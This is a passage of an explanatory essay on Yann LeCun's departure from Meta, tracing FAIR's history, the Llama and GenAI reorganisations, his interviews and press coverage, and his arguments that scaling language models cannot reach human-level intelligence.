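# Why Yann LeCun left Meta: his account of the dispute over research direction

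## LeCun, FAIR and Meta's turn to language models, 2013 to 2024

Yann LeCun is a French-born computer scientist and one of the researchers who laid the groundwork for modern artificial intelligence. In 2013 he founded the AI research laboratory at Facebook (renamed Meta in 2021), and he worked there for twelve years. In November 2025 he announced that he would leave to start a company. He explained his reasons in an interview with Heikkilä, *Computer scientist Yann LeCun*, which the Financial Times published in January 2026. The main one was a disagreement about research. Meta had bet on large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, but LeCun thinks they cannot lead to superhuman intelligence. He also criticised how the company had handled its own models and whom it had hired to run the work.

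LeCun had much less authority over Meta's models than his title, chief AI scientist, suggests, and his account of the dispute has to be judged with that in mind.

### From Bell Labs to Facebook

LeCun grew up in the suburbs of Paris and trained there as an engineer. He finished a doctorate in 1987 on neural networks, programs made of many simple connected units that learn by adjusting the strength of their connections. Most computer scientists then regarded the idea as a failure. He spent a postdoctoral year in Toronto with Geoffrey Hinton, one of the few who disagreed, and in 1988 joined AT&T Bell Labs in New Jersey. There he developed the convolutional neural network, which applies the same small pattern detectors to every part of an image so that it can recognise a shape anywhere in it. Banks used his system to read cheques. According to *The rise of Yann LeCun, the 65-year-old NYU professor*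 (Smith, 2025), it at one point processed 10% to 20% of all cheques in the United States. LeCun, Hinton and Yoshua Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award, the most prestigious prize in computer science, for their work on deep (many-layered) neural networks.

Bell Labs lost much of its funding in a corporate shake-up and was split among different subsidiaries, Heikkilä reports. According to Facebook's biography of LeCun, he headed a research department at AT&T Labs from 1996, then spent a short time at the NEC Research Institute in Princeton, and became a professor at New York University (NYU) in 2003. He had therefore already seen one corporate laboratory lose much of its funding when Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, called him in 2013.

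Zuckerberg wanted an AI unit and invited LeCun to dinner at his house in California. LeCun agreed to join on three conditions: he would keep his job at NYU, he would not move to California, and the new laboratory would publish its research results. Zuckerberg accepted all three. The promise to publish matters most for what came later, because it applied to the whole laboratory and not just its director. LeCun recalled to Goldman (2024), in *How Mark Zuckerberg has fully rebuilt Meta around Llama*, that it was also the first thing he raised. He asked whether Facebook would open-source its work and told Zuckerberg that "nobody has a monopoly on good ideas". Zuckerberg replied that the company already gave away its platform software.

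Facebook announced the laboratory on 9 December 2013. In a post reproduced by Drobnis (2013) in *Facebook creating new Research Lab in Artificial Intelligence*, LeCun described an "ambitious, long-term goal" of major advances in the field and said he would direct the lab while staying at NYU part-time. The news report *Facebook joins NYU in artificial intelligence lab (Update)* (2013) also described a more immediate purpose, which was to use the social network's enormous store of data.

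### What the dispute is about, in plain terms

A large language model (LLM) is a program that predicts what comes next in a text by assigning a probability to each possible next word. In *Learning Abstractions*, a published conversation with a Google executive, LeCun explains that this is easy because the number of possible words is finite (LeCun and Manyika, 2026). To produce an answer, the model picks a likely next word, adds it to the text and predicts again. Developers first train the model on huge amounts of writing, adjusting its internal numbers to improve its predictions. Usually, people then rate its answers, or a computer checks them if the task is a program or a mathematical proof, and developers train the model further to make high-scoring answers more likely.

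In LeCun's definition, a world model takes an estimate of the state of the world at time *t* and a proposed action, and predicts the state at time *t* + 1. A robot with such a model could predict that a cup will fall if pushed past the edge of a table, without having to try it. Given a target state by the user, the system can also search for a sequence of actions that the model predicts will lead there. LeCun calls this planning, and he has spent years trying to get machines to learn such models from video.

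A model's weights are the internal numbers that determine how it processes information. A company that sells access to a chatbot normally keeps them to itself. When a company releases open weights, other people can download the model, run it on their own computers and modify it. Meta has preferred to call its releases "open source", though "open weights" is more exact. In October 2024 the Open Source Initiative, the body that coined the phrase "open source", objected that Meta's use of it confused users, since Meta restricted how people could use the models and did not disclose the data behind them.

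A benchmark is a standard test, such as a fixed set of programming or mathematics problems, that developers use to compare models. Much of the argument over whether a given Meta model succeeded is about benchmark scores.

### A research laboratory inside a product company

The laboratory was called Facebook AI Research, or FAIR; the company later kept the initials but changed the name to Fundamental AI Research. In its mission statement, it promised "open research for the benefit of all". It started in Menlo Park, London and Manhattan, added Paris in 2015, and later opened smaller sites in cities including Montreal and Tel Aviv. People who worked there remember a great deal of freedom. One former researcher told Goldman (2025), in *Meta’s AI research lab is ‘dying a slow death,’ some insiders say*, that "you could pitch a project to your manager and just do it", whether the subject was robotics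 or speech recognition. William Falcon, who did part of his doctoral research at FAIR in 2019, compared it to a professor's life with more computing power and better pay. Facebook used some of the work in its products, for example to tag friends in photographs and find extremist posts.

LeCun directed FAIR for its first years and reported to Facebook's chief technology officer, Mike Schroepfer. In January 2018, Quartz reported that Jérôme Pesenti, a former IBM executive, would oversee both FAIR and the separate group that built AI into Facebook's products. LeCun became chief AI scientist and now reported to Pesenti, who reported to Schroepfer. He kept control of FAIR's research direction but gave up its day-to-day running, including the management of more than a hundred researchers, which he said he was "quite happy" to hand over.

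LeCun objected to the idea that Pesenti had replaced him. According to Analytics India Magazine's *Why Did Facebook Shake Up Its AI Research Team?*, he said that Pesenti's post was new and that FAIR's own management had changed several months earlier. He described his job as scientific direction, AI strategy and speaking for the company's research outside it. Whichever date is right, he had stopped managing the laboratory about five years before Meta released its first Llama model.

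In June 2022, Meta broke up its central AI organisation and gave most of the teams to product groups, arguing that a central unit had difficulty integrating its technology deeply into products. FAIR went to Reality Labs, the division that makes virtual- and augmented-reality devices. Meta (2022) promised that the laboratory's "mission and charter will remain unchanged" and listed its leaders as Joelle Pineau, Antoine Bordes and LeCun. Pesenti, who had designed the new structure, left the company. Axios' *Meta reorganization aims to decentralize Facebook's AI efforts* (2022) reported that LeCun would stay in his role and that a new company-wide team of AI leaders would report to Pineau. LeCun now reported to Andrew Bosworth, the chief technology officer and head of Reality Labs.

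It is a little unclear when Pineau, a computer scientist at McGill University in Montreal, became the sole head of FAIR. The Associated Press (2025) gives the date as 2023, but she was one of its leaders before that. There is no account of LeCun returning to the post in these years.

Goldman calls FAIR's move to Reality Labs a seeming demotion and reports that it prompted many FAIR researchers to leave. Meta explained its rationale in *Celebrating 10 Years of AI Innovation + the Future of AR/VR*, written for the laboratory's tenth anniversary. It said that smart glasses would need an assistant that could interpret what the wearer sees and hears, and that FAIR was the right team to extend language models to do this. By then, however, other parts of the company wanted language models much sooner.

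### Llama and the GenAI organisation

FAIR had built language models before ChatGPT. In November 2022 it released Galactica, a model trained on scientific texts, with a public demo. Galactica made up research papers and wrote confidently about the benefits of eating crushed glass, and Meta took the demo down after three days of intense criticism. Twelve days later OpenAI released ChatGPT, which also made up information but became hugely popular.

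A small team at FAIR in Paris built the next model, Llama, which Meta released in February 2023. Because of Galactica, Meta required researchers to apply for the weights and did not license them for commercial use. LeCun explained on X, with some bitterness, that the last time Meta had made a language model available to everyone, people had told the company it would destroy the fabric of society. The weights leaked within weeks, and developers' eagerness to use them surprised Meta's executives.

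Within days of the release, Zuckerberg set up GenAI, a new product group for generative AI. Axios' *Meta revamps AI unit to get generative tech into products* (2023) quoted him on 27 February as writing that he wanted it "to turbocharge our work in this area". Fortune (2023) reported that the group began with dozens of employees from teams across the company, including FAIR. GenAI's head, Ahmad Al-Dahle, had spent sixteen years at Apple and had worked on metaverse products at Meta. He described the job as building state-of-the-art models and putting them "in product at record speed".

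Al-Dahle reported to Chris Cox, the chief product officer, while LeCun and Pineau still reported to Bosworth. For most of 2023, then, Meta's research laboratory and its language-model product group answered to different executives, and LeCun was outside the product group's chain of command.

Llama 2 followed on 18 July 2023, and accounts of who built it conflict. Goldman credits Pineau and FAIR, and says that a GenAI team under Manohar Paluri, a Meta vice-president, took over Llama only afterwards. In a November 2025 post on X, summarised in Blockchain.News' *Yann LeCun Clarifies Role in Llama AI Models* (2025), LeCun attributed Llama 1 to the FAIR team in Paris and Llama 2, 3 and 4 to GenAI, which would mean that FAIR lost Meta's language models after a single release. The two accounts may conflict less than they seem to, since GenAI had drawn people from FAIR five months before Llama 2's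 release and the same researchers could have been counted as part of either group.

More than half of the first Llama paper's fourteen authors left Meta within six months of its publication. Goldman cites a report in The Information that many of them left after a fight over computing resources with another Meta research team, whose rival model the company eventually dropped. Two of those who left co-founded the French company Mistral AI.

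In a post written only days after he announced that he would leave Meta, LeCun said he had done no direct work on any Llama model. By his account, he has worked since 2018 on world models, planning and self-supervised learning from video, in which a system learns by predicting parts of its data and needs no human labels. Others have credited him with a broader role. When he announced his departure, Reuters wrote that he had guided breakthroughs in "large-scale language modeling", among other things. His account fits the reporting lines, which had kept him out of the management of GenAI from the start, though he may have wanted to distance himself from Llama after its reputation had fallen.

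LeCun says he had a part in the decision to release Llama 2 openly, which Meta's leaders argued about in weekly calls. Some executives opposed release, asking how Meta would ever charge for something it had given away and who would be liable if a criminal used the model for hacking. Two US senators had already written to Zuckerberg to complain about the first Llama. LeCun and Pineau argued that outside developers would improve the model faster and more cheaply than Meta could alone. French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled* reports that at the VivaTech conference in Paris in June 2026, LeCun named Bosworth as his ally in these debates and recalled Zuckerberg ending them with an instruction to go ahead. Goldman's article gives much the same account and was written while LeCun was still at Meta and on good terms with it, so he did not invent this role after the break.

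Meta kept the model's training data secret and restricted the model's use by companies with more than 700 million monthly users, which in practice meant Meta's largest competitors. Everyone else could download the weights and build commercial products on them.

### One boss for research and product

In January 2024 Zuckerberg moved FAIR out of Reality Labs and into the same part of the company as GenAI. LeCun and Pineau now reported to Cox, as Al-Dahle already did. Kahn (2024), in *Mark Zuckerberg just escalated the war for AI talent*, described this as a merger of two advanced AI efforts, and PYMNTS's *Meta Pivots AI Focus to Product-Level Progress in Latest Restructuring* wrote of "a single group". Zuckerberg's milder statement that he was bringing the two efforts "closer together" was more accurate. FAIR kept its name and its head, and when Meta reorganised its product teams again in May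 2025, Axios' *Meta shuffles AI team to compete with OpenAI and Google* (2025) reported that the laboratory remained separate from the new structure.

After the consolidation, FAIR still existed as a unit, but its leaders reported to the executive in charge of products. Pineau said it made "a lot of sense" to put the laboratory close to the apps, and pointed out that its research had often reached products within a few months even before the change. A former FAIR leader called the consolidation a "blow".

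Meanwhile, GenAI released Llama 3 models in April and July 2024, and the largest of them matched or beat the best closed models from OpenAI and Anthropic on several benchmarks. By November, developers had downloaded Llama models more than 600 million times. Heikkilä's summary of the story, in which the models after Llama 2 "were duds", is therefore wrong about Llama 3, though it may be fair to Llama 4, which came out in April 2025. At the end of 2024, Meta's turn to language models looked like a success, and the people responsible for it worked in an organisation that LeCun had never run.

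### Timeline, 2013 to January 2026

- December 2013: Facebook announces its AI laboratory, with LeCun as director.
- January 2018: News breaks that Jérôme Pesenti oversees all of Facebook's AI work. LeCun is now chief AI scientist and reports to Pesenti.
- June 2022: FAIR moves into Reality Labs, under Andrew Bosworth.
- November 2022: Meta withdraws Galactica; OpenAI releases ChatGPT.
- February 2023: Meta releases Llama 1 to researchers and creates the GenAI organisation under Ahmad Al-Dahle.
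- July 2023: Meta releases Llama 2 with open weights.
- January 2024: FAIR joins GenAI under Chris Cox, who becomes LeCun's manager.
- April and July 2024: Meta releases the Llama 3 models.
- April 2025: Meta releases Llama 4, to heavy criticism.
- June 2025: Meta invests $14.3 billion in the data-labelling company Scale AI and hires its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs. LeCun's reporting line moves from Cox to Wang, Smith writes.
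- August 2025: Meta splits the division into four teams. FAIR is one of them, under Robert Fergus, according to Outlook Business' *Meta Splits AI Group into Four Teams to “Accelerate” Push Toward Superintelligence*.
- 19 November 2025: LeCun announces that he will leave at the end of the year.
- December 2025: LeCun is in talks with investors that would value his new company, AMI Labs, at roughly $3.5 billion, reports Smith (2025), in *AI whiz Yann LeCun is already targeting a $3.5 billion valuation*.
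- January 2026: The Financial Times publishes its interview with LeCun. By 7 January his remarks about Wang are news in their own right, in Semafor's *AI ‘godfather’ LeCun slights Meta’s superintelligence chief Wang* (2026).

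## What LeCun said about leaving, and to whom

Melissa Heikkilä interviewed LeCun over lunch in Paris in December 2025. He had announced that he was leaving Meta but still worked there, and he was looking for investors for his new company. He had left by the time the Financial Times published his remarks in January.

LeCun remembered his early years at Meta fondly. Windows Central quotes him describing the place as a "tabula rasa with a carte blanche". Inc.'s *Zuckerberg’s Former Top AI Researcher Goes Scorched Earth on Meta* (2026) adds his remark that "money was clearly not going to be a problem". He had worked there happily for most of twelve years, so his reasons for leaving must be things that changed towards the end.

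### The reasons in the interview

The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* quotes LeCun as saying in the interview that staying at Meta had become "politically difficult". The phrase alone doesn't explain much, since almost any executive who has lost an argument could say it, but he went on to describe the politics.

LeCun's complaint in the January interview was partly about the new staff. In mid-2025 Meta had recruited researchers from rival companies for its new AI division, with offers as high as $100 million, and LeCun called these recruits "completely LLM-pilled". At the VivaTech conference in Paris in June 2026, he defined the term as believing that bigger language models lead to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. "They took the pill, and now they're hypnotized," he said, according to French Tech Journal. He had doubted language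 models for years while working next to people who built them, but now Meta had hired a large group of believers and put one of them, Alexandr Wang, above him.

LeCun also told Heikkilä that he was "sure there's a lot of people at Meta, including perhaps Alex," who would prefer that he not tell the world that LLMs are a dead end on the way to superintelligence. He said his integrity as a scientist would not let him comply. Such a wish is plausible, because Meta was spending billions of dollars on language models while its chief AI scientist was telling audiences that the technology could not do what the company wanted from it. But LeCun did not say that anyone had asked him to stop. His words "sure" and "perhaps" suggest that he was guessing at what other people wanted, so the interview does not establish that Meta tried to silence him.

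Another reason was commercial, as his research had industrial uses that did not interest Meta. He explained this more fully in July 2026 at the RAISE Summit, a technology conference in Paris. The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT* reports that he said world models would first be useful for controlling complex systems such as factories and engines, and that Meta is a company built to connect people, with no business selling process control. In a January 2026 interview with MIT Technology Review, he gave the examples of a jet engine, a steelworks and a chemical plant, each with thousands of sensors, and said that no existing technique can model such a system as a whole.

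This is a reasonable argument for working somewhere else, but it is weaker for some uses of world models than for those LeCun expected to come first. In the same MIT Technology Review interview, he named smart glasses as another application. They would track what the wearer is doing, predict the next action and help with it. Meta sells smart glasses and had cited them as a reason for putting FAIR in its hardware division, so at least one use of world models was part of Meta's business.

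Finally, investors had become willing to pay for research, which explains why he could leave more than why he wanted to. In 2013 Zuckerberg offered him a large laboratory, a generous budget and permission to publish, which few other people could have offered. By the end of 2025 a well-known scientist could hope to raise the money from venture capitalists, without having to fit his work to a social network's plans.

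### How much of it was about Zuckerberg

Many accounts describe the departure as a clash between LeCun and Zuckerberg, a version of events that predates the interview. On 11 November 2025, eight days before LeCun announced he was leaving, Fortune (2025) described "a deeper strategic divide" in which Zuckerberg had turned towards rapid deployment. In January the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wrote in *Marcus weighs in (mostly) for LeCun* that Zuckerberg and Wang had made it impossible for LeCun to stay by sidelining him.

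LeCun, however, told Heikkilä that Zuckerberg liked his research on world models. At VivaTech in June he said that both Zuckerberg and Bosworth had backed the work, and he said much the same at the RAISE Summit in July. He did not describe a quarrel with Zuckerberg on any of these occasions. He probably meant to distinguish Zuckerberg from other people at Meta, and was not just being polite about a famous former boss, because he was not polite about those other people in the Heikkilä interview.

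LeCun said the friction was with the GenAI organisation and the newcomers. He said FAIR kept coming up with "really cool stuff" that the people building Meta's products should have used, but they preferred low-risk methods that had already worked. He added that a company that does this falls behind.

The trouble with GenAI explains LeCun's frustration, but it can't be what finally made him leave. LeCun says Zuckerberg lost confidence in the people behind Llama 4 after its release in April 2025 and "basically sidelined the entire GenAI organization". GenAI, which had ignored FAIR's ideas, had therefore lost much of its influence well before November. The division under Wang was new in the second half of 2025.

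LeCun said at VivaTech that Zuckerberg created TBD Lab, the small group that builds Meta's most advanced models, in 2025 to bridge FAIR and the Llama organisation, and that FAIR's researchers ended up working towards the lab's short-term goals. This complaint, that TBD Lab was taking too much from FAIR, more or less reversed the earlier one that GenAI had taken too little.

Zuckerberg was responsible for nearly all of this. He set up both GenAI and TBD Lab, and he put Wang in charge of the new division. At the RAISE Summit, LeCun said that Meta had concentrated throughout 2025 on catching up with its rivals on language models, in the belief, which he does not share, that scale alone would produce human-level AI. In the MIT Technology Review interview, he said that Zuckerberg had made the choices he thought best for the company, and that he had perhaps not agreed with all of them. He gave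 the example of the closure of FAIR's robotics group, which he called a strategic mistake. Robots are one of the main things LeCun wants world models for, so the group's work was close to his own.

LeCun and Zuckerberg disagreed about where Meta put its people and money and which work it rushed. The quality of LeCun's research doesn't seem to have been in dispute. A chief executive can like a research programme and still decide that something else is more urgent, though for the person running the programme the result may not be very different from hostility. Marcus's word "sidelining" fairly describes the result, but it is a poor guide to Zuckerberg's opinion of the research, for which LeCun is so far the only source.

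### What he said on other occasions

LeCun has talked about his departure many times, which makes it possible to check the Financial Times interview against his other statements.

In November 2025, LeCun announced that he was creating a company to continue Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI), a research programme he had pursued for several years with colleagues at FAIR, at NYU and elsewhere. The post contains no complaint, and Fortune (2025), which quotes it, says that it emphasised continuity. At VivaTech, LeCun explained that AMI was also FAIR's internal name for its world-model work, and said that Joelle Pineau had led that work until she left Meta in 2025. The announcement agrees with what he said later, but it doesn't explain why the project had to move out of Meta.

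LeCun complained on the Information Bottleneck podcast in December that AI laboratories were becoming secretive. He made a similar complaint to MIT Technology Review in January. He said American companies feel they must become less transparent as competition increases, and he called this a strategic error. In his view, OpenAI had gone from very open to very closed, Anthropic had always been closed, and it remained to be seen how open Meta would be.

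LeCun was much milder in his MIT Technology Review interview, which appeared in the same month as the Financial Times one. He said that FAIR had been extremely successful at research but that Meta had been less successful at turning the research into technology and products. This repeats his complaint about GenAI but doesn't suggest that the product teams had been timid. He said that people make decisions rationally and that there was no reason to be upset. When the interviewer asked whether Meta could become a customer of his company, he said it could be the first. He did not consider the companies direct competitors, since Meta was concentrating on generative AI and language models and he was working on the physical world.

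The two interviews differ greatly in tone, and some of that must come from the questions, because a question about his new boss will draw a different answer from one about his new company. The facts are the same in both. LeCun also reminded MIT Technology Review that he was not FAIR's director. He said he had run the laboratory for four or five years and had rather hated it, because he is not good at managing people's careers. That agrees with the record of his job changes at Meta and makes it less likely that he left because somebody else got a management post he wanted.

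Later in January he broadened his criticism from Meta to the whole industry. *Turing award winner, Yann Lecun, doesn't believe that LLMs are the way*, a blog post, reproduces part of a New York Times article by Cade Metz, published on 26 January 2026 and headlined as a warning that the technology "herd" is marching into a dead end. In the article LeCun argues that companies will reach this dead end after years of work and hundreds of billions of dollars. If he is right that they have all made the same bet, he could not have solved his problem by moving to one of Meta's competitors, which helps explain why he started a company.

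In May 2026, LeCun discussed his departure on the AI podcast Unsupervised Learning, in the episode *Yann LeCun on Leaving Meta, Breaking The LLM Paradigm* (2026). According to the episode's publicity, he said he had had "zero technical influence on Llama", contrary to the public narrative. This is hard to reconcile with some of the coverage of the January interview. Windows Central reports that after ChatGPT came out, Zuckerberg asked LeCun to develop a language model for Meta, and LeCun agreed on condition that it would be open source and free. The Decoder reports that he has had almost nothing to do with the language-model project since the original Llama came out, which allows for some involvement before that.

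These versions can be reconciled, since LeCun could have agreed that his laboratory would build a model, left the work to a team in Paris and had no influence on how the team did it. Windows Central's account of the condition is harder to accept, because Meta restricted the first Llama to researchers and its leaders were still arguing months later about whether to open Llama 2. If Zuckerberg did accept LeCun's condition, the agreement settled little. LeCun most likely had a real say in how Meta released its models and hardly any in how it made them. This matters for the rest of his account because the less he had to do with Llama, the less blame he deserves for its failures and the less he could have seen of them himself.

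LeCun gave a further reason in June, when the journalist Steven Levy interviewed him at VivaTech. He said people at Meta had drawn FAIR into short-term work and had also talked of restricting what its researchers could publish. According to French Tech Journal, the two together made him decide to leave. The Decoder's report of his Financial Times interview contains nothing about publishing restrictions, and he had only been noncommittal about Meta's openness when he spoke to MIT Technology Review. He may have added the reason later, when Meta had moved away from open models and the charge was easier to make, or he may have been more careful in the weeks around his departure. If the talk was serious, it would be one of his best reasons, since freedom to publish was one of his three conditions for joining the company. But he did not say that Meta had adopted such a restriction before he left.

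By July, LeCun was explaining his departure much like an ordinary business decision, without mentioning Wang. He said that Meta and his research had gone in different directions and that the first customers for world models would be industrial companies, so it made sense to leave and speed up the work on his own.

LeCun's accounts changed little in substance from November to July. In all the longer ones, he says that Meta was putting more and more of its effort into language models, that he thinks this is a mistake, and that the company's leaders are nevertheless well disposed towards him. He differs from one account to another in how much he blames particular people. His January interview with the Financial Times is the harshest and best known. At VivaTech he insisted that he was not bitter and still had good relations with Zuckerberg and Bosworth.

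### What he saw, what he heard and what he predicted

LeCun's statements include different kinds of evidence. He knew firsthand whom he reported to, which of FAIR's ideas the product teams had used, whether his FAIR colleagues were spending their time on TBD Lab's goals, and that the robotics group was gone. He presumably knew what Zuckerberg had said to him about world models. On these matters he is a witness with a stake in the story, and a document or a second witness could confirm or contradict him.

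LeCun has less direct knowledge of Llama 4. He told Heikkilä that its benchmark results "were fudged a little bit", but he says he did no work on the model, so he must have learned this from colleagues or from the public criticism that followed its release. His account of Zuckerberg's reaction can be partly confirmed from outside, since Meta did take the work away from GenAI. The quotations don't make clear whether LeCun saw how upset Zuckerberg was or heard about it from others.

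LeCun called Wang "inexperienced" and said he had no experience with research or with what attracts researchers and puts them off. Wang had built a data-labelling company, so his lack of research experience is a matter of record. The claim that he didn't understand researchers is LeCun's opinion, formed in the few months since June 2025.

LeCun also said that many people had left Meta's AI groups and that others "who haven't yet left will leave". He told Heikkilä that early "baby" versions of his own systems would be ready within a year and full-scale ones a few years after that. On the Unsupervised Learning podcast, he predicted that the industry would recognise the shift away from language models by early 2027. He was more cautious about the $100 million offers, saying that the future would tell whether they had been a good idea. Whether these forecasts come true can show if he had good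 judgement in leaving, but not if his account of what happened inside Meta is accurate.

### His interest as a founder

LeCun had a company to promote when he gave the interview. Bloomberg's *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026) reported in March that investors had put $1.03 billion into it. They had much more reason to fund it if they suspected that language models would not be enough, so his claim that LLMs are a dead end is also his sales pitch. His statement that Meta had filled up with people who could not see this was useful publicity for his company.

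The money does not explain why LeCun holds this view. Semafor notes that he has argued since the beginning of the ChatGPT era that scaling language models won't lead to superintelligence, and for most of that time he was paid by a company that was scaling them. The money may have made him more outspoken. Metz observed that he had become "increasingly vocal" after leaving Meta, but people often do once they no longer have an employer to embarrass, and there is no good way to tell the two explanations apart.

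LeCun's interest also gives him a reason to be kind to Zuckerberg, since Meta might become a customer, and that is a reason to discount his praise a little as well. But he was openly rude about the man who runs Meta's AI division, who would presumably have an opinion on any such purchase, which suggests LeCun wasn't trying very hard to win Meta's business.

### How the press told it

News coverage in early January was mostly about Wang. CNBC's *AI godfather says Meta’s new 29-year-old AI boss is ‘inexperienced’* (2026) and another news report, *Yann LeCun calls Alexandr Wang 'inexperienced'*, both paired that remark with LeCun's warning of a staff exodus. Inc. called the interview "scorched earth" and wrote that LeCun had "abruptly left the company in November", though he had given notice and stayed until the end of the year. The Decoder took its headline from his remark that nobody tells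 a researcher like him what to do.

These reports quote LeCun correctly but selectively. The headlines left out that, in the same remarks, he said Wang "learns fast" and "knows what he doesn't know". A reader who saw only the headlines would conclude that a 65-year-old scientist had left because he could not bear to work for a 28-year-old. The new reporting line clearly did annoy LeCun, but it was one of several grievances. Semafor, which also called the interview an "outburst", was more accurate in treating a disagreement about the future of AI as the main issue.

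Marcus and LeCun have been attacking each other for years, but Marcus wrote that he was "basically on LeCun's side in the fracas". He said that LeCun knows more about AI than either Zuckerberg or Wang, and that Wang had no business telling LeCun what to think. His support shows that even a critic of LeCun could find his decision reasonable. It is not independent evidence that LeCun was right about language models, because Marcus had no inside knowledge of Meta and has long had doubts about language models himself.

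The same article contains what may be the best argument for Meta's side. Marcus doubts that LeCun's new company will succeed. He thinks that a world model has to contain explicit, structured knowledge about things like time, space and causality, and that LeCun's design is just another neural network whose workings nobody can inspect. He points out that LeCun worked on it at Meta for several years with a reasonably large team and had "not a whole lot to show for it". If Meta's managers agreed, they could have chosen to spend the money elsewhere without being infatuated with language models, since those already had hundreds of millions of users and LeCun's design had produced only a handful of papers.

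### Meta's reply

Neither Meta nor Zuckerberg seems to have responded publicly to the interview, so the company has neither confirmed nor contradicted what LeCun said about TBD Lab, the talk of restricting publication, or Zuckerberg's liking for his research. Large companies seldom argue with former executives in the press, so the silence is not necessarily an admission.

Wang replied four months later, in May 2026, on Core Memory, a podcast hosted by the journalist Ashlee Vance. The podcast presented the episode, *Meta's AI Chief On AI Beef, New Models And Life With Zuck*, as the first time Wang had spoken about his year at Meta. Business Insider's *Alexandr Wang wants AI's feuding leaders to take a chill pill* (2026) reports that he had met LeCun in India a few weeks after the "inexperienced" remark. Wang said LeCun had also congratulated the division on Muse Spark, the model it released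 in April. He called LeCun "a notable, very outspoken person" and said that everyone always knows what LeCun is thinking.

Wang's answer was friendly but did little to rebut LeCun. In Business Insider's account, Wang did not dispute that he lacked research experience or say whether he had wanted LeCun to keep his opinion of language models to himself. LeCun did not respond to Business Insider's request for comment. The congratulations, if Wang remembers them correctly, support LeCun's claim that he bears no grudge. Wang hoped their relationship would improve as Meta came closer to superintelligence, which LeCun does not believe Meta can reach with language models.

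## LeCun's argument that language models are a dead end

LeCun says that large language models are useful, but that making them bigger will never produce human-level intelligence, let alone superintelligence. In LeCun and Manyika, his conversation with the Google executive, he says there is "no question in my mind" that machines will one day be as intelligent as people in every domain, though by another route. He also admits he was surprised that such a simple form of prediction worked so well on text, after he had spent at least ten years trying to make machines learn by predicting video.

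LeCun often calls language models a "dead end", but his arguments mostly support the weaker claim that they are "not enough" to reach human-level AI. If engineers one day built a human-level system that included a language model, language models would have been incomplete, but hardly a dead end.

LeCun makes three main arguments: that text contains too little information about the world, that errors accumulate as a model writes, and that a language model cannot plan or predict the results of its actions. Any of these could be wrong even if the others are right, and the evidence from 2025 and 2026 counts much more strongly against some than others.

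### What a four-year-old has seen

LeCun likes to compare the text that goes into a language model with what a small child sees. Yang (2026), in *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练 AI 永远无法达到人类水平智能*, goes through the sum as LeCun gives it in an interview clip that was circulating in November 2026. Language models read and write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a token takes up about three bytes of storage. Companies train the largest models on 20 to 30 trillion tokens, nearly all the text that is publicly available on the internet. At the upper figure, that makes

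30 × 10¹² tokens × 3 bytes ≈ 10¹⁴ bytes,

or about 100 terabytes. LeCun puts the flow of data through the optic nerve at about 2 megabytes a second. At that rate, 10¹⁴ bytes would take

10¹⁴ ÷ (2 × 10⁶) = 5 × 10⁷ seconds ≈ 14,000 hours

to arrive. By LeCun's count a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, so the child has taken in about as much data by eye as the largest language models have taken in from text. LeCun adds, according to The Next Web, that a person would need about 400,000 years to read all that text, which is roughly right for someone who reads eight hours a day.

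LeCun's arithmetic is correct, but it shows that a language model and a four-year-old have taken in about the same amount of data. If the amount of data alone determined ability, the two should be about equally capable. His conclusion that nobody will ever reach human-level AI by training on text alone therefore needs a further premise, that sight provides something important that text leaves out.

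Bytes measure how much space data takes up, which is a poor guide to how much a learner can get from it. Two successive frames from a video of an empty room are nearly identical, so the second adds very little. A twenty-word sentence in a physics textbook can sum up centuries of observation. People have already selected and compressed what is in text, but not what a baby sees.

LeCun replies that visual data is redundant but also dense with information about how the world works. The redundancy supports his argument, because self-supervised learning, in which a system predicts some parts of its data from others, only works if the parts are related. A stream of random numbers has no redundancy, so there is nothing in it to learn. A child learns that unsupported things fall by seeing it happen thousands of times.

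So redundant data can be useful, but this doesn't show whether text lacks anything essential. Children born blind get none of the 2 megabytes of visual data a second in LeCun's calculation, yet they grow up with normal intelligence and a good understanding of objects and space. They can still touch and hear, and they can act on things and find out what happens. Their case suggests that contact with the world may matter much more than the number of bytes.

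In a January 2022 interview, LeCun said that no language model, however powerful, would ever learn from text that pushing a table also moves an object sitting on it. Within about a year, chatbots were answering questions about this correctly. Text evidently contains more everyday physics than he had expected, though answering such a question is still far from being able to clear a table.

The comparison is stronger evidence that children learn more efficiently than language models. A four-year-old has heard at most some tens of millions of words, roughly a millionth of what a large language model reads, and can already hold a conversation. In *Objective-Driven AI*, the slides for a Harvard lecture, LeCun (2024) complained that machine learning needs huge numbers of labelled examples or "insane amounts of trials", while people and animals learn new tasks very quickly. This suggests that children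 have a better way of learning, but it doesn't show that there is a limit to what language models can achieve with theirs. A company with enough text and electricity may not mind the inefficiency.

An obvious response to the data argument is to train on pictures and video too, as AI companies have done for years. LeCun says that cutting images into small squares, turning the squares into tokens and feeding them to a gigantic model "doesn't work that well". When a camera pans across a room, a model cannot predict exactly what will come into view, so if it has to predict every pixel it produces a blurry average. If he is right, the underlying problem is the method of prediction rather than the shortage of visual data in text, and his own design, JEPA, is meant to fix that method.

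### Errors that accumulate

LeCun put forward his argument about errors in 2023, at a debate at NYU on whether language models need sensory experience in order to understand anything. A page of Japanese notes, *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る*, reproduces the posts in which he defended it. Language models are autoregressive, which means that each new token depends on the ones before it. Suppose that every token has a probability *e* of taking the answer off course, that the errors are independent of one another, and that the model can never get back on course. Then the probability that an answer of *n* tokens is right is

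P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ.

With *e* = 0.001 and *n* = 1,000, this is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.37. A model that goes wrong once in a thousand tokens would fail on nearly two-thirds of thousand-token answers, which are about a page and a half of English. At 10,000 tokens it would succeed about once in 22,000 attempts. Halving *e* through better training only doubles the length of answer the model can manage at a given success rate. LeCun wrote that training can reduce *e* but can't eliminate the problem, even with human feedback. In September 2025, two months before he announced that he would leave Meta, he told another NYU audience that "Auto-Regressive LLMs are doomed", according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*.

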